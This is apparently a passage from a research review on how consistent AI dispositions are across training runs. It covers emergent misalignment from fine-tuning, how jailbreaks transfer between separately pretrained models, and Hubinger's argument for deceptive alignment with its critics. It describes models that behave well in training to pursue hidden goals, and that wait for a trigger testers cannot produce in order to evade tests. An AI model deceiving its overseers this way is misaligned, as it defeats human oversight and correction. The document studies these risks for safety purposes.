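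The directions also stopped matching. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the medical and financial directions had an average similarity of 0.77, but the medical and insecure-code directions had one of −0.04, which means they were essentially unrelated. Removing a direction from the activations of the medical model had these effects:

| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The medical model's own | 1.30% |
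| The insecure-code model's | 15.28% |

A developer who found the direction in one misaligned model and used it to treat another could therefore make the second model worse.

Li, Dai and colleagues found that the original model's activations partly predict how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers will be. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far each test prompt lay from the average training prompt in those activations. The closer the prompt, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. Across twelve combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. They reported the best layer for each combination, which inflates the figure, but many other layers showed the same trend. When they instead told the original models to act evil, the average correlation was close to zero. Fine-tuning therefore seems to spread bad behaviour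 outwards from the training data rather than switch on one evil character that every model contains.

There is little evidence on whether seeds affect misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives misalignment rates of 5.25%, 4.25% and 2.25% for three seeds of the same insecure-code training. The first rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to about 15%, so these runs can't show whether seeds matter. Differences in example length can also make results misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, largely because they differed in length from the bad ones. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

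### Refusals across separate runs

All those models came from further training of a finished model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared models from separate runs of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They did three pretraining runs on each of 25 collections of text, then made two safety-trained versions of each resulting model, using the same examples in a different order. This produced 150 models with a billion weights each.

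The researchers then gave every model 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past a model's refusals. They collected 20 answers to each prompt and compared how often the models failed to refuse. The last column below gives the chance that a jailbreak that works on one model at least 90% of the time also does so on the other.

| What two models have in common | Correlation between their failures | A reliable jailbreak carries over |
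|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Data only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Two models pretrained on the same text were only slightly more alike than two pretrained on different text. Using the same seed didn't make models much more alike either. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run from its original starting weights, with the data in the original order, the new models had a correlation of only 0.844 with the old ones and with each other. Graphics chips don't always do the same arithmetic in the same way, and these tiny differences were apparently enough to produce a different model.

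A correlation of 0.811 is still high, partly because almost any safety-trained model refuses the bluntest requests and complies with the strongest jailbreaks. For prompts that combined a standard jailbreak template with a standard request, the researchers subtracted the average effect of each template and each request. This increased the difference in correlation between the first two rows of the table from 0.210 to 0.525. The runs had all learned to refuse, and they differed mainly in which combinations of template and request jailbroke them.

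The training text explained about 49% of the variation in how often a model failed, the pretraining run 32% and the order of the safety examples 19%. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was most effective against both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared only their training data. A developer can therefore predict a new run's overall failure rate better than its particular weaknesses.

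The first row shows near-perfect agreement, but the BERT copies that McCoy and colleagues trained learned to treat word order quite differently from one another, even though they also started from one pretrained model. So repeating the last stage of training can give nearly the same disposition every time, but developers can't rely on it. Chang and colleagues also describe work by Lu and others in which copies of one run that differed only in the last 1% of their pretraining text refused differently after identical later training. Chang and colleagues' own models are small, and nobody has done the same experiment with several runs of a very large model.

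### Which values change together

A developer who trains a model to follow one value may change others without meaning to. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied this with 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They trained four models on 49 of the values, one value at a time, and tested the results on all 66 using situations in which two values conflict. If a model follows a value in a share $a$ of the situations before training and $a'$ after it, the effect is

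$$G=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a,\\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a.\end{cases}$$

For example, a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the remaining gap, so $G$ is 0.5. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives −0.5.

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these effects before training. Comparing the written descriptions of two values predicted almost nothing, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Comparing a model's activations as it applied each value worked much better, with a correlation of 0.45 out of a possible 0.89 or so for any such similarity measure. A developer can therefore get some warning of side effects from activations, but similar descriptions are little evidence that two values will change together.

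For each model, they also made a table of how similar its representations of the 66 values were to one another. The correlation between tables averaged 0.84 across two model families, two sizes and two training methods. This is some of the best evidence that models organise values in similar ways. But a model can represent honesty as close to fairness without being honest or fair, so the result is mostly about models' knowledge. The similarities only partly predicted the effects of training, which are closer to dispositions.

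### Deceptive alignment when runs differ

Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a model behaves well in training because it has some other aim, and good behaviour helps it to keep that aim until it can act on it. Evan Hubinger set out the best-known argument that training will favour such models in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). He assumes that training has become demanding enough that any successful model understands what its developers want. Three kinds of model could then get perfect marks:

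- an **internally aligned** model has the intended goal itself;
- a **corrigibly aligned** model aims at whatever it identifies as its developers' wishes;
- a **deceptively aligned** model has a different long-term goal and behaves well as a means to it.

The three behave identically in training, so Hubinger asks which one training would tend to produce. He answers separately for high and low path dependence.

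Under high path dependence, the order of events in training matters. Early on, a model picks up rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as collecting gold coins in a game. Later it learns that it is in training and what its developers want, and its knowledge of the intended goal becomes more accurate than the goal it pursues. Training could then correct the goal bit by bit, or make the model aim at its developers' wishes. Hubinger expects both routes to be long, because there are many slightly wrong goals and many slightly wrong ways to identify those wishes. Similarly, a duckling that identifies its mother as the first thing it sees will be wrong if a person hatched the egg.

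The third route is to make the existing goal long-term. A model whose goal is to get gold coins forever, and which understands its situation, has a reason to do whatever training rewards now. Hubinger thinks this is the shortest route, so he expects deception to be the usual result, even though training runs could differ.

After that, training does not correct the goal, because a model whose goal is to get coins behaves as well as one whose goal is to get stamps. The goal is then like the weight $c$ in the one-unit network, which the loss did not affect. A hundred training runs could produce models that behave identically, each with a different goal.

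### Deceptive alignment when runs agree

Under low path dependence, every run ends with the kind of model that training favours overall, whatever happens on the way. Hubinger considers two likely biases in training, towards simple models and towards fast ones. He divides a model's complexity into its knowledge of the world, its method of planning and its goal. All three kinds of model need about the same knowledge and planning, so the difference in complexity comes from the goal. The intended goal may be very complicated, whereas a deceptive model can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one.

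A preference for speed would favour the aligned models, since a deceptive one has to work out each time that good behaviour serves its aim. Hubinger doubts this would be enough, because developers get better results from larger models that do more computation. He therefore expects deception here too, and in this case every training run would produce it.

He measures the strength of such a preference in bits, each of which doubles the odds. If training favoured deceptive models by 10 bits, the odds would be $2^{10}$, or about a thousand to one. Ten runs would then almost certainly all produce deceptive models that looked well behaved, so convergence between the runs would not make the models safe.

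### Replies to the argument

Robert Kirk, commenting on the talk, questioned whether an aligned model needs a more complicated goal than a deceptive one. A deceptive model needs an accurate representation of what its developers want in order to behave well in training, and an aligned model could aim at that same representation. This objection seems strong, because the case for deception under low path dependence rests mainly on the difference in complexity.

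Kirk also doubted that making a goal long-term is a small change, since the model must be able to plan that far ahead. And he doubted that a model's understanding would get far ahead of its goal. If the goal is built from the same concepts as the model's knowledge of the world, the two should improve together.

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* examines the path in more detail. Gradient descent moves in small steps, each of which has to improve performance. It isn't clear that caring about gold coins over a slightly longer period would improve performance, so training might never start down that path. An aligned goal may also be closer than Hubinger suggests. A model that already collects round gold things needs only a small correction to collect gold coins. However, many long-term goals would give a model a reason to deceive, and Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that one of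 them is close to wherever the model starts.

Another commenter asked why developers couldn't expose a deceptive model by testing it on inputs unlike its training data. Hubinger replied that the model could wait for a signal that testers can't produce. For instance, it might behave well until it sees the factors of a particular enormous number. Nobody can yet find those factors, but the model could check them by multiplying. He expects traps to catch some early deceptive models, but he thinks that training against the examples they reveal could make a model more cautious instead.

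These are arguments about what training would do, and people who accept much of the reasoning still disagree widely about the odds. Hubinger roughly estimated a 60% chance that deceptive alignment causes an existential catastrophe. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, found that estimate quite implausible and put the total risk from misalignment this century at about 20%.

### What a shared disposition is evidence of

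Suppose twenty runs of a model all admit their mistakes in testing. The developer wants to know whether they are honest or only appear so because that serves another aim. Bayes' rule gives the effect of the evidence:

$$\frac{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{agreement})}{P(\text{deceptive}\mid\text{agreement})}=\frac{P(\text{honest})}{P(\text{deceptive})}\times\frac{P(\text{agreement}\mid\text{honest})}{P(\text{agreement}\mid\text{deceptive})}.$$

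If honest and deceptive models would both admit their mistakes in these tests, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, even if the developer tests twenty more models. To shift the odds, the developer needs a test on which the two kinds of model would behave differently.

Since all twenty models admitted their mistakes in the tests, another model trained with the same data and method will probably do so in similar tests. This agreement also suggests that the cause is something the training runs have in common. So if the developer examines one model closely and finds that it admits only the mistakes a user would notice, the other nineteen are suspect too. The developer should then change the data or the method, not just the seed.

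How widely the prediction applies depends on what the runs share. If all twenty are fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, their agreement may reflect that model alone. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that a model from a new pretraining run would probably have the same general tendency to refuse but fail on different prompts, so the developer would have to search for its weaknesses again.
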